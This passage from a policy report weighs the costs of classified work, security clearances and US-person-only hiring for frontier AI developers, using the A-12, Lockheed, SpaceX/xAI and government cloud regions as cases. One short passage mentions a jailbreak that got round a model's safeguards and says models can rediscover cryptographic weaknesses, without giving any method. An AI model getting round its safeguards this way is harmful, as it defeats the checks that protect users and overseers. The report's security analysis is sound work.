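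Abba worked in that office and later testified for the government against the contractors, so he had reason to defend the office's work. But the Inspector General confirms that Christle first saw the reports in March 1990 and reached his estimate almost immediately.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy among four causes of the programme's failure. Officials working for Cheney and the navy secretary could not examine the programme properly, and people passed information by word of mouth instead of in writing. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visiting General Dynamics had to give the company their notes for a security review. The company lost one set and later concluded that it contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

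#### What ordinary mismanagement caused

The navy's inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly, and did not blame secrecy for most of the failure. The navy's programme manager had access to the warnings but gave superiors a lower estimate. According to Abba, an admiral withheld bad news about costs to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage. Beach also found that government auditors at both plants had not carried out required checks. A later audit found that the government had overpaid the companies by $227 million, which the navy said it recovered.

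The companies had other problems too. They had too little experience with the composite materials the aircraft needed, and planned nine months for a stage that normally took 14. They were also rivals for another fighter contract, and a Pentagon analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they seemed reluctant to share technology with each other. *A-12 Avenger II*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that managers on both sides preferred optimistic recovery plans to their own cost data.

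Secrecy made some of this mismanagement easier. Betti told investigators that he had given Christle's estimate little weight because Christle was a "new kid on the block". Christle was new to the A-12 because its security rules had kept him out. Still, the people in charge had his warning for nine weeks before the companies' admission and did not act on it. The inquiry recommended fixing gaps in oversight caused by security rules. A developer with a cleared group could close such gaps by putting a few independent reviewers on the access list from the first day.

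#### The claim that nobody could test

General Dynamics had another explanation for the delays, which Chesney (2011) describes in *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision*. The company argued that it fell behind because the government had not shared its superior knowledge of stealth technology. If so, the companies were paying to solve problems that people on other secret programmes had already solved, which would be a much more direct harm from secrecy than poor oversight.

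The courts could not examine this claim without revealing state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that in such a case a court should leave the parties where they were when they sued, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets* reports that the companies had spent $3.88 billion. They reached a final settlement with the government only in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

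### Losses that Lockheed could not describe

Lockheed Martin has recently lost large sums on two classified programmes. It recorded them as reach-forward losses, which means that when a company expects a contract to lose money, it records the whole expected loss at once, including costs that it has not yet paid. The annual report gives these figures, along with unclassified losses from the same period:

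| Year | Programme | Expected loss recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Classified aeronautics programme | $555 million |
| 2024 | Classified missile and fire control programme | About $1.4 billion |
| 2025 | The same classified aeronautics programme | $950 million |
| 2025 | Canadian maritime helicopters | $570 million |
| 2025 | Turkish utility helicopters | $95 million |

The classified losses total about $2.9 billion. Lockheed told shareholders in its annual report that it could not specifically describe its classified programmes and that security rules limited what it could say about their risks and disputes. Shareholders could see that operating profit in the missile segment had fallen from $1.54 billion in 2023 to $413 million in 2024, but not what Lockheed was building or which part had gone wrong.

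Fixed prices explain the losses better than secrecy does. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed hit by $2B in charges on 2 classified programs* (2025) attributes the 2024 losses to higher engineering costs than expected and other difficulties. The aeronautics contract had a fixed price, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses*, so Lockheed had to bear the overrun. In an *Earnings call transcript* from January 2025, management said that both contracts were several years old and that the company no longer treated any competition as one it must win. This suggests Lockheed had bid too low. The unclassified helicopter programmes also lost money, and Boeing has lost billions on the KC-46, an unclassified tanker aircraft with a fixed-price contract.

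Secrecy did make it harder for investors to judge management's reassurances. In January 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) told them that "derisking actions" in the previous quarter had left it well placed for the year. Six months later it recorded the $950 million loss. The chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the programme team had "discovered new insights" (Montalbano, 2025, *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter*). Investors had no way to tell whether the team could have discovered them earlier. Anthropic's shareholders could face the same difficulty if the company goes public and classified contracts become a large part of its business.

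### What an AI developer could separate

An AI developer's secret and commercial products can share far more than Boeing's do. The same model might answer a customer's tax question, write code for the company's engineers and analyse documents for an intelligence agency. The developer may have trained it with code that hundreds of employees can read, on a computing cluster that also runs the company's other work.

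Government deployment is the easiest part to separate. A developer can copy a finished model onto a classified network, where cleared staff adapt and run it, much as Boeing adds military electronics to a finished airframe. But if they train the copy on classified documents, the model may be able to reproduce their contents, so the altered weights could not return to the commercial side. The cleared team would have to repeat its work for each new model. If a new model arrived every 13 weeks and took six weeks to adapt and test, government users would be without the latest model almost half the time.

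Custody of the weights also looks separable from other work. Few people need to copy or move the files, and everyone else can use the model through an interface that does not expose the weights. But limiting who handles the weights does not limit what other employees can learn by asking the model questions.

Only part of dangerous-capability testing can be confined to cleared staff. Cleared testers could use classified information about weapons in a closed room and send out a short verdict on whether the model is safe to release. But if they find a way round the model's safeguards, the engineers who fix those safeguards need to know how the method works. If the Fable 5 jailbreak had been classified, Anthropic's repair team would have needed clearances too.

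Cryptography research has a similar problem. A company can restrict a list of weaknesses to a small cleared team, but if the team found them with a general-purpose model, other people with access to that model may be able to find them again. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore limited their models as well as access to the findings.

Training methods look the hardest to separate. A new method soon becomes part of the code and settings for a training run, and the people who fix failed runs need to understand it. A developer can hide some code in separate repositories, as OpenAI says it does. For instance, researchers could use a secret program for selecting training data without seeing its code. This is practical for a program that seldom changes, but much less practical for a method that researchers revise every week. AI agents that search and edit code for employees would need the same access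 limits as those employees.

Dividing the computing cluster is possible but wasteful. If a developer reserved a fifth of its chips for cleared staff who used them only half the time, a tenth of its computing power would sit idle. The largest training runs may also need most of the cluster at once. During such a run, the engineers who maintain the machines could have access to the sensitive work, so they would need vetting too.

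A developer could therefore set up a cleared group for government work, and perhaps another for the weights, without reorganising the rest of its research. To protect its training methods in the same way, it would have to clear most of its researchers and many of its infrastructure engineers, which is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed.

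## How long does hiring take when a job needs a clearance?

In the newest official figures, a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average. A researcher who joined a frontier developer in January could therefore expect to start classified work in September, provided the developer already had a facility clearance and a classified contract. This delay is a nuisance for a small group doing government work, but it would affect most of a developer's hiring if the developer had to clear most of its researchers to protect its training methods.

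### From offer to access

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides vetting into six steps. First, the employer makes a conditional offer and sponsors the new hire. Second, the hire fills in the questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Third, officials run quick checks of credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records, and may grant an interim clearance based on the results. The last three steps are the full investigation, the adjudicator's decision and continuous vetting.

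DCSA presented its latest waiting times for contractors' staff on 2 September 2026. ClearanceJobs gives the breakdown, in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (submitting the application) | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

These are averages of all cases. At both levels the decision takes longer than the investigation. According to the minutes of a March meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, NISPPAC (2026), the reason was that DCSA had worked through its pending investigations quickly, which left adjudicators with a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases. DCSA expected to speed up decisions by the next quarter by closing the simple cases first, but in September adjudication still took about four months.

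DCSA's totals leave out the further approval needed for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or a special access programme. This stage can be slow. A Pentagon official told the committee that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut SCI processing times by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. Industry members complained that efforts to fix the nomination process across the military departments had stalled for more than a year.

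### The trend since 2018

The government had a backlog of about 725,000 background investigations in April 2018, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). Top Secret investigations took 411 days at their worst. ClearanceJobs' *Background Investigations* reports that by around 2020 DCSA had cut that time to 79 days and the backlog to 205,000.

After that improvement, Top Secret cases took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, GAO told Congress in February 2026. In early 2025 the fastest 90% averaged 206 days from start to finish, against a goal of 114. Times then fell again. The figures below come from GAO, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

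| Period | Cases counted | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 206 | 122 |
| July to September 2025 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 220 | 109 |
| October to December 2025 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 205 | 92 |
| October to December 2025 | Contractors' staff, fastest 90% | 227 | 156 |
| January to March 2026 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 148 | 85 |
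| Reported September 2026 | Contractors' staff, all cases | 243 | 197 |

A developer should plan with contractor wait times, because the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). In late 2025, contractors' staff waited 11% longer than the government-wide average for a Top Secret clearance and 70% longer for a Secret clearance.

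DCSA's 227-day figure covered only the fastest 90% of cases, while its later 243-day figure covered all of them, so the rise does not show that the process slowed down. Including the slowest tenth can raise the average considerably. Between April and June 2026, Top Secret investigations across the government averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone.

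DCSA's published times from 2020 to 2024 are also too low because the agency dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately at each stage, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). DCSA corrected the method from the start of fiscal year 2025, so part of the increase around then may come from the correction. The figures also left out up to 15 days that applicants spend filling in the form and fixing mistakes. Officials planned to start counting that time in fiscal year 2026.

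DCSA's queue of investigations is growing again. It rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the council's main report shows 121,000 for the same quarter. The military and other agencies sent in more requests, and continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed investigation.

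### Foreign relatives, residence and travel

Applicants who have family abroad or have lived or worked there probably make up a good part of the slowest tenth. An investigator can check an address in Ohio with a phone call or a database search. A former employer in Shenzhen may not answer, and the investigator may have no other reliable records. The adjudicator must then weigh each foreign relative or contact, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Walsh and colleagues explain that a case takes longer when it has more information to verify and more issues to resolve.

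DCSA's averages do not separate these applicants from the rest. Cleared Pathway's *How Long Does a Security Clearance Take* lists foreign contacts and travel among the things that can stretch a Top Secret case to a year or more, but the guide is anonymous and therefore weak evidence. A contested case takes longer still, because before DCSA can refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, government lawyers review the written reasons, usually within 45 days.

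Refusals are rare. The head of the office that hears these cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. A developer with many naturalised researchers could have a lower success rate, because the figure includes people who already held a clearance and employers have little reason to sponsor someone they expect to fail. The developer would probably still lose more people to the wait than to refusals.

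### Companies that start from nothing

A company without classified work has no sponsor for clearances, so a developer that wants to clear its researchers only to protect its commercial secrets cannot begin the process.

A developer with a sponsor still faces a lot of paperwork. DCSA rejected 53% of sponsorship packages, and the average package went through 1.93 rounds, according to DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023). The company has until day 45 to submit fingerprints and clearance applications for its key managers, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. If those managers needed Top Secret clearances and waited the average time, they would be cleared around day 288, more than nine months in. Interim clearances could shorten this.

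Accrediting a secure facility can take longer than clearing the people who will work in it. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, so a researcher cleared after eight months could wait another four to ten for somewhere to do classified work. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on another provider's systems, which might suit a young AI company better than building its own facility. OpenAI already has cleared staff, so it has presumably been through most of these delays.

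### How many people would be waiting

Suppose a developer hires 10 people a month for cleared jobs and each waits eight months for a clearance. At any time, 80 people are waiting. If 3% of them withdraw each month, 78% of each month's hires remain at the end of the wait (0.97 to the eighth power). The hiring and withdrawal rates are illustrative, but eight months is almost exactly the official average for a Top Secret clearance. The table repeats the calculation for other waits, using a 30.4-day month.

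| Wait | Waiting if nobody withdraws | Waiting if 3% withdraw each month | Share of each intake that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, contractors (243 days) | 80 | 71 | 78% |
| Secret, contractors (197 days) | 65 | 59 | 82% |
| Government's Top Secret target (75 days) | 25 | 24 | 93% |

The developer would have to hire nearly 13 people a month to fill 10 cleared jobs a month at the Top Secret level. That number depends heavily on the withdrawal rate, which is hard to guess. People with offers from other AI developers might leave much faster than 3% a month, while people already doing interesting unclassified work at the company might hardly leave at all.

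The US government's civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA was rebuilding its workforce after cuts the year before and gave priority to operational teams and regional staff.

AI models can also improve a lot in eight months. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it would double 2.2 times in 243 days, growing almost fivefold. A researcher hired for a job designed around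 models that could handle four-hour tasks would start when models could handle tasks of nearly 19 hours. The researcher might be just as valuable by then, but the project could well have changed or finished.

### What employers do with people who are waiting

The quickest solution is interim access. Between April and June 2026, the agencies that report these times took an average of 24 days to make a preliminary decision for Top Secret-level positions and 11 days for Secret-level ones. If every hire in the model got an interim clearance in 24 days, about eight people would be waiting instead of 80. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80% of people in vetting start work before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and many of those who start early never need to see classified information.

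In GAO's survey, an estimated 45% of contractors said interim decisions had become faster under the current reforms. However, the government can refuse to grant an interim clearance, or withdraw one at any time. Applicants whose first checks raise questions about relatives abroad seem less likely to get one, so interim access would probably help a developer's US-born staff most.

While a new hire waits for a clearance, the employer can delay the start date or give them other work. A defence contractor that bills the government for cleared work may have little else for them to do. An AI developer has plenty of unclassified work, so it loses much less during the wait, as long as the cleared group stays small. If the developer put all its research behind a clearance, as Aschenbrenner suggested, a new researcher would have almost nothing useful to do for eight months.

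#### Hiring people who are already cleared

Someone who already holds a clearance can start much sooner. In mid-2019, DCSA took an average of 40 days to accept an existing clearance, but in 2026 it took one or two days. Those figures cover moves within the Defense Department's system. A move from an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons laboratory may take longer, and GAO found in 2024 that officials lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept one another's clearances.

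Continuous vetting can also delay a transfer. LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told the September meeting that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes, ExecutiveGov reports. DCSA has not given employers a reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

Employers already compete aggressively for cleared staff, according to ClearanceJobs, which very likely raises their pay. It is unclear how much extra an AI researcher can earn for holding a clearance, but the wait for a new one puts a rough limit on what a developer should pay. Suppose a researcher costs $600,000 a year, is half as useful while waiting, and stays for three years. An eight-month wait then costs the developer $200,000 in lost work, so an existing clearance would be worth up to about $67,000 a year, or 11% of the researcher's cost. If the researcher could do nothing useful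 while waiting, the figure would double to 22%. An interim clearance after 24 days would instead reduce the original 11% to about 1%.

The larger difficulty is that few people have both a clearance and recent frontier research experience. A developer that hired only people who already have clearances would avoid the wait for clearances but might have to accept weaker researchers.

### Proposals to shorten the wait

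The most detailed proposals come from the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, in its report on surge hiring for an AI crisis. It estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and Top Secret with SCI access from six months to more than a year. Its recommendations include:

- an expedited route for AI security experts that agencies could open in a crisis, with money for more investigators
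- greater use of interim clearances and of clearances that other agencies have already granted
- a more lenient and consistent approach to past drug use, which LawAI thinks may disqualify or discourage people in Silicon Valley
- a national reserve corps of experts whom the government would clear in advance and call up when needed.

The government would sponsor reservists' clearances, so the reserve corps would avoid the rule that stops contractors from clearing people before they have classified work. A developer that employed reservists would have some researchers with current clearances, but those researchers would still need a classified contract and a need to know before they could use their clearances at work. LawAI's proposals would not help non-citizens, who it acknowledges make up a significant share of AI experts in the United States.

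A permanent priority queue for AI developers would delay other applicants very little. The 120 hires a year in the model are less than 0.1% of the roughly 142,000 initial Top Secret-level investigations that the Performance Accountability Council reported for the year to March 2026. Ten developers hiring at that rate would still account for less than 1%. The objection is more about fairness, since every agency and contractor can argue that its own work is urgent.

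DCSA is also trying to speed up the process for everyone by using AI to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Separately, 39 agencies use a service that automatically approves cases with few or no problems. This automation should give adjudicators more time for difficult cases. But a researcher with parents in Chengdu would still need a human decision, which is now the slowest part of the process.

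## What does hiring only US persons cost? SpaceX and other companies under ITAR

Checking whether someone is a US person adds almost no time to hiring. SpaceX applies this check to most of the people it hires and requires clearances only for some of its government work. It leads the world in rocket launches despite turning away most engineers on work visas. In February 2026 it bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which put a frontier AI developer inside a company that had long hired under export rules.

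### Why SpaceX draws the line at the door

Rockets that launch satellites use much of the same technology as intercontinental ballistic missiles. The State Department therefore lists space launch vehicles alongside ballistic missiles on the US Munitions List, which sets out what the ITAR cover. The list also covers unpublished engine designs. SpaceX confirms in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering, that it needs government permission to release controlled technology to foreign employees.

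SpaceX could lawfully employ a German programmer on a work visa and keep them away from rocket designs, but it mostly avoids having to do this by restricting who can apply. Its job posting *Sr. Materials Engineer, Starshield* uses the company's standard wording, which requires applicants to be US citizens, green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum, or to be eligible for State Department authorisation. The last option allows for a foreign engineer with a licence, but Zero G Talent, a space-industry job board and a fairly weak source, reports that a licence takes six months or more and that SpaceX rarely seeks one for an individual.

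The layout of SpaceX's sites helps explain the policy. According to Centre Law Group's *Elon Musk’s Space X Test Limits of US Law*, the company argues that merely letting a foreign person see its technology could break the export rules. At Starbase, its headquarters in Texas, engineers and production staff share a large building next to the rocket factory. A foreign employee there might need an escort to walk to a meeting.

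Because SpaceX checks immigration status when hiring, two of its engineers can usually discuss a failed engine test without asking about each other's status. The company has fewer candidates to choose from but needs fewer barriers between colleagues. An AI developer that split its workforce into cleared and uncleared staff could hire from the larger pool but would have to maintain those barriers.

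### The cleared group inside

Some jobs at SpaceX also require a security clearance for classified work. About a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or roughly $3.7 billion, came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The $18.7 billion includes revenue from xAI and the social network X. Some of the government work is for NASA, the civilian space agency, and needs no clearance. Many of the cleared jobs are at Starshield, a separate satellite network for national security customers.

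Starshield uses Starlink's technology, factories and rockets, and adds stronger encryption and customers' own sensors. An uncleared engineer can therefore improve the parts the two satellites share while cleared colleagues work on what the government wants to keep secret. The materials engineer in the Starshield posting must meet the ITAR condition and be able to obtain a Top Secret clearance, so green-card holders at SpaceX cannot move to these jobs until they become citizens.

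SpaceX sometimes hires people before they have a clearance. In another posting, it requires a Top Secret clearance but tells applicants they may not need it on their first day. If the government refuses the clearance, SpaceX may change the job or dismiss the employee. SpaceX can therefore put new hires to work during the wait, which averages eight months for contractors' staff, but the new hires bear much of the risk of a refusal.

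Some of the cleared jobs are in AI. In May 2026 SpaceX advertised for a *Mission Integration Engineer, AI (Starshield)* with a Top Secret clearance, based in Hawthorne, California, where it also builds commercial rockets and Starlink terminals. The company also has a classified cyber assurance programme that checks classified systems against contracts and regulations (SpaceX, *Sr. Classified Cyber Assurance Analyst*, 2026). The number of its 22,000 employees who hold clearances is not public.

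### Who SpaceX loses, and whether it slows down

The US-person rule mainly affects recent immigrants. Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, became a US citizen in 2002, the year he founded SpaceX. An equally able engineer who arrived last year on an H-1B visa would have to wait for a green card before working there, which can take many years for people from India and China.

SpaceX still has plenty of applicants, and its filing says it accepted under 2% of those who applied for engineering jobs in 2025. We can't tell from that rate how many strong engineers were ineligible or never applied. The company also warns investors that a significant part of the talent pool for advanced engineering is international and that tighter immigration rules could limit its hiring. It also mentions sponsoring visas, so the US-person rule cannot apply to every job in the company.

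The limit has not stopped SpaceX from working fast. It launches more orbital missions a year than any other organisation, including China's national programme, according to Wikipedia's *SpaceX*. Its factory in Redmond, Washington, made about 70 Starlink satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026. SpaceX claims to revise its designs in weeks, compared with years at some older companies, because it makes most of its parts itself.

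These results show that a company can exclude most visa holders and still be the fastest in its industry. SpaceX might have done even better without the exclusion, but there is no similar company that hires freely to compare it with. Its American rivals work under the same export rules.

### The Justice Department's suit

SpaceX's hiring rule used to be stricter than the export rules required. On 24 August 2023 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to hire or consider them. Both groups are US persons, so SpaceX could have shown them rocket designs without a licence. They are also protected by the Immigration and Nationality Act, which bans some kinds of hiring discrimination, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

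Musk wrote on Twitter in June 2020 that US law required at least a green card to work at SpaceX, because rockets are advanced weapons technology. This was not true for refugees and people granted asylum. The Justice Department counted more than 10,000 hires over the period in its complaint, only one of whom had applied as an asylee. The jobs at issue ranged from rocket engineer to cook and dishwasher, according to Miller Mayer's *DOJ Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring* (2023). After the suit, Musk said SpaceX had repeatedly been told that hiring anyone without permanent residence would be a crime.

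The case never reached a decision on the hiring itself:

- **2023.** The department filed its complaint with an administrative court of its own. SpaceX sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the way such judges are appointed and protected from removal was unconstitutional, and won an injunction that halted the department's case.
- **24 January 2025.** Four days after President Trump took office, the Texas judge paused SpaceX's suit because the department was considering ways to resolve the dispute, as Hoff (2025), in *DOJ Seeks End Of SpaceX Challenge To Immigrant Bias Case*, reported.
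- **20 February 2025.** The department asked the judge to lift the injunction briefly so that it could drop its case. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it filed the motion to dismiss the next day.
- **3 March 2025.** Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reported that the case was over.

Musk was by then a prominent adviser to Trump. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) noted that this could be one of the first cases against his companies to end under the new administration. The dismissal therefore gives other employers little legal reassurance. A later administration could bring a similar case against an AI developer, and SpaceX itself now lists refugees and people granted asylum as eligible.

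The department did not challenge the exclusion of people on work visas, who are by far the larger group among engineers. The act's ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect them. It does protect most green-card holders, and an employer can insist on citizenship only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An AI developer could thus choose to restrict research to US persons, but it would probably break the law if it restricted that research to citizens without such a requirement.

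### Excluding too many people, and too few

A company can also discriminate in how it checks status. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about its export screening. It had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although a green card was enough to establish that they were US persons. It had also combined the export check with the separate Form I-9 check, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire is permitted to work.

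The department published guidance for employers on the same day, explaining that export rules do not require or allow them to hire only citizens and advising them to keep the I-9 check separate from the export check. A National Law Review article on both cases gives the same advice. The I-9 check applies to everyone and lets employees choose which valid documents to show. The export check matters only for those who will see controlled information. A developer that demanded a passport from every new researcher "for export reasons" would repeat General Motors' mistake.

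Companies that fail to control what their foreign employees can access face much larger penalties from a different agency, the State Department. It settled two such cases in 2024.

| Company | Date | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | April 2023 | Demanded unnecessary documents from green-card holders | $365,000 |
| Boeing | February 2024 | 199 alleged ITAR violations, including downloads of technical data by foreign employees and contractors | $51 million, of which $24 million could go to improving compliance |
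| RTX, formerly Raytheon | August 2024 | 750 alleged ITAR violations, including foreign employees' access to technical data and trips to Iran, Lebanon and Russia with company laptops | $200 million, of which $100 million could go to improving compliance |

Boeing's case is the closest to an AI developer's position. Three of its employees in China downloaded controlled data from a company library 25 times between 2013 and 2017. Boeing was allowed to employ them, but they could open files in the library that they weren't authorised to see. A developer with a single code repository, such as the one OpenAI's staff complained about, could make the same mistake if anything in the repository came under the ITAR.

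Boeing's penalty was about 140 times General Motors', and RTX's was nearly 550 times. The State Department's cases against Boeing and RTX involved many more violations, some of which had nothing to do with foreign employees, so the ratios exaggerate the difference. Still, a company lawyer who looked at these three settlements would probably advise excluding a doubtful candidate. The incentives push companies towards a stricter rule than Congress or the State Department wrote, and SpaceX's old practice may have been an example.

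### xAI inside SpaceX

When SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, it at first kept the two workforces apart. Because of rules on sharing defence and space technology, xAI's staff could not open SpaceX's internal sites or work directly with its employees without approval, according to a staff memo described in Briefly's *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*, a summary of a Business Insider report. SpaceX's staff might get access to xAI's tools, however, and a rocket engineer who pasted a design into one of them could expose it to any foreign xAI employee who maintained the system.

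The companies were also legally separate. Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*, citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX had kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary to protect itself from xAI's debts and lawsuits. At this stage xAI did not seem to apply SpaceX's hiring rule even to government work. A March posting for technical staff on its government team in Washington, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), ended without the ITAR wording. xAI advertised a cleared version of the job in Los Angeles at the same time, so it already had a cleared group or was building one.

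The separation did not last. In April Michael Nicolls, a vice president at Starlink, became xAI's president, and in May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Wikipedia. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that in June another Starlink engineer took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok.

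The merged AI business, now called SpaceXAI, has put SpaceX's ITAR clause into at least some of its job postings. The clause appears in SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer*, in its *Senior Employment Counsel*, which is for a lawyer in Palo Alto, California, and in xAI's *Technical Recruiter*, which still uses the old company name. An employment lawyer's work does not involve designing rockets, so the clause is most likely there because SpaceXAI's staff now share systems or buildings with SpaceX. If so, it probably applies to many research jobs as well, though these three postings do not prove it.

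The rocket company's data has therefore brought an AI developer's new hires under a US-person rule, although no official has decided that AI models are weapons. The clause is addressed to applicants, and what happened to foreign researchers already working at xAI is undocumented.

The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left xAI, according to AI Directory, which cites TechCrunch's coverage. The account does not link the departures to the hiring rule. xAI had also been through a merger, an audit by SpaceX and Tesla, and a restructuring, and by April Musk was the only remaining co-founder. SpaceX told investors in June that the tight labour market had made recruitment harder, particularly in AI, and that it had not finished integrating xAI. It did not separate the effect of export rules from that of competition for the same people.

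### How far SpaceX is a precedent

American rocketry once depended heavily on foreigners. After the Second World War the US Army brought over Wernher von Braun and more than 100 other German rocket engineers, who later led development of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance on suspicion of communism, and in 1955 it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

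When Musk founded SpaceX, the United States had half a century of experience with large rockets, and the company could hire from the many citizens who had worked on them and train new graduates. AI today looks more like rocketry in 1950, since most of the leading researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad.

The two fields also recruit at different degree levels. SpaceX can have a good mechanical engineer with a bachelor's degree design a valve or a fuel tank, while AI developers hire many researchers with doctorates. National Science Foundation surveys have long shown that students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, but only a small share of bachelor's degrees in engineering.

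The effect of hiring only US persons depends on the size of the hiring pool as well as the share of it that the rule excludes. Suppose SpaceX wants the best 200 engineers from a pool of 10,000, a fifth of whom are not US persons but are just as good as the rest. It can fill every job from about the top 250, or 2.5% of the pool. If an AI developer wants the best 200 of only 500 people who have trained frontier models, and half of the 500 are not US persons, it has to hire from about the top 400, or 80% of the pool. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that barely affects a company hiring from a large pool could badly weaken one that needs rare experience.

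Competition also makes hiring only US persons more damaging for an AI developer than for SpaceX. Other American rocket companies follow much the same rule, so they gain little when SpaceX turns away an engineer on a work visa. But if one AI developer turned away a researcher, that person could join another the next month, unless the government imposed the rule on all AI developers.

SpaceX also had its rule in place as it grew, so it could plan its factories and recruitment around it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already employ many foreign researchers. If they adopted the same rule now, they would have to dismiss people who built their current models, obtain licences for them, or put up the internal barriers that the rule lets SpaceX avoid.

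## Can screened staff run the systems alone? US-person-only cloud regions

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run computer systems for the US government. Unlike SpaceX, which largely limits its hiring to US persons, they employ engineers all over the world and let only some of them touch the government's systems. An AI developer that reserved its most sensitive systems for vetted staff would face the same problem as these companies, which is that sooner or later something breaks and the person who knows how to fix it isn't allowed access.

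### What the government clouds promise

A cloud region is a group of data centres where customers rent computing power and storage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has two regions called GovCloud for US government work. AWS physically isolates them from its other regions, gives them separate logins and allows only vetted US citizens to administer them. Microsoft's Azure Government also has its own hardware. Microsoft verifies that operators are US citizens and puts them through the same tier of background investigation required for a Secret clearance.

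Google relies less on separate buildings. Customers of its Assured Workloads service use Google's ordinary US data centres, with software controls that limit where their data can go and which Google staff can reach it.

The Pentagon's minimum rules for cloud staff come from its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) divides information into impact levels:

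| Information | Who may have access to the systems |
|---|---|
| Public (Level 2) | Anyone, including foreign persons |
| Sensitive but unclassified (Levels 4 and 5) | US persons |
| Secret (Level 6) | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |

AWS and Microsoft are therefore stricter than the Pentagon's guide in their unclassified government regions, since a green-card holder would meet the guide's rule but not theirs.

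Cleared staff run the Secret and Top Secret regions, which are separate from the other regions. To host Secret information, a cloud company must have a facility clearance or show that it can get one. DISA also requires at least five employees who have passed a Top Secret-level investigation, so that the government can hold sensitive meetings with them. Even cleaners need an investigation or an escort to enter the server rooms.

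The companies have been less strict about customer support than about administration. AWS used to assign some GovCloud support cases to engineers outside the United States, and brought in US-based engineers when a case required access to restricted resources. AWS (2026) announced in June that US citizens on US soil would handle technical cases by default, at any hour, though on its blog the company promises only to make "every reasonable effort" to do so. According to a reply on a Microsoft forum about the company's government services, foreign specialists may help when a case needs no access to the protected systems, such as a printing problem in Word (Microsoft).

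### A fault at three in the morning

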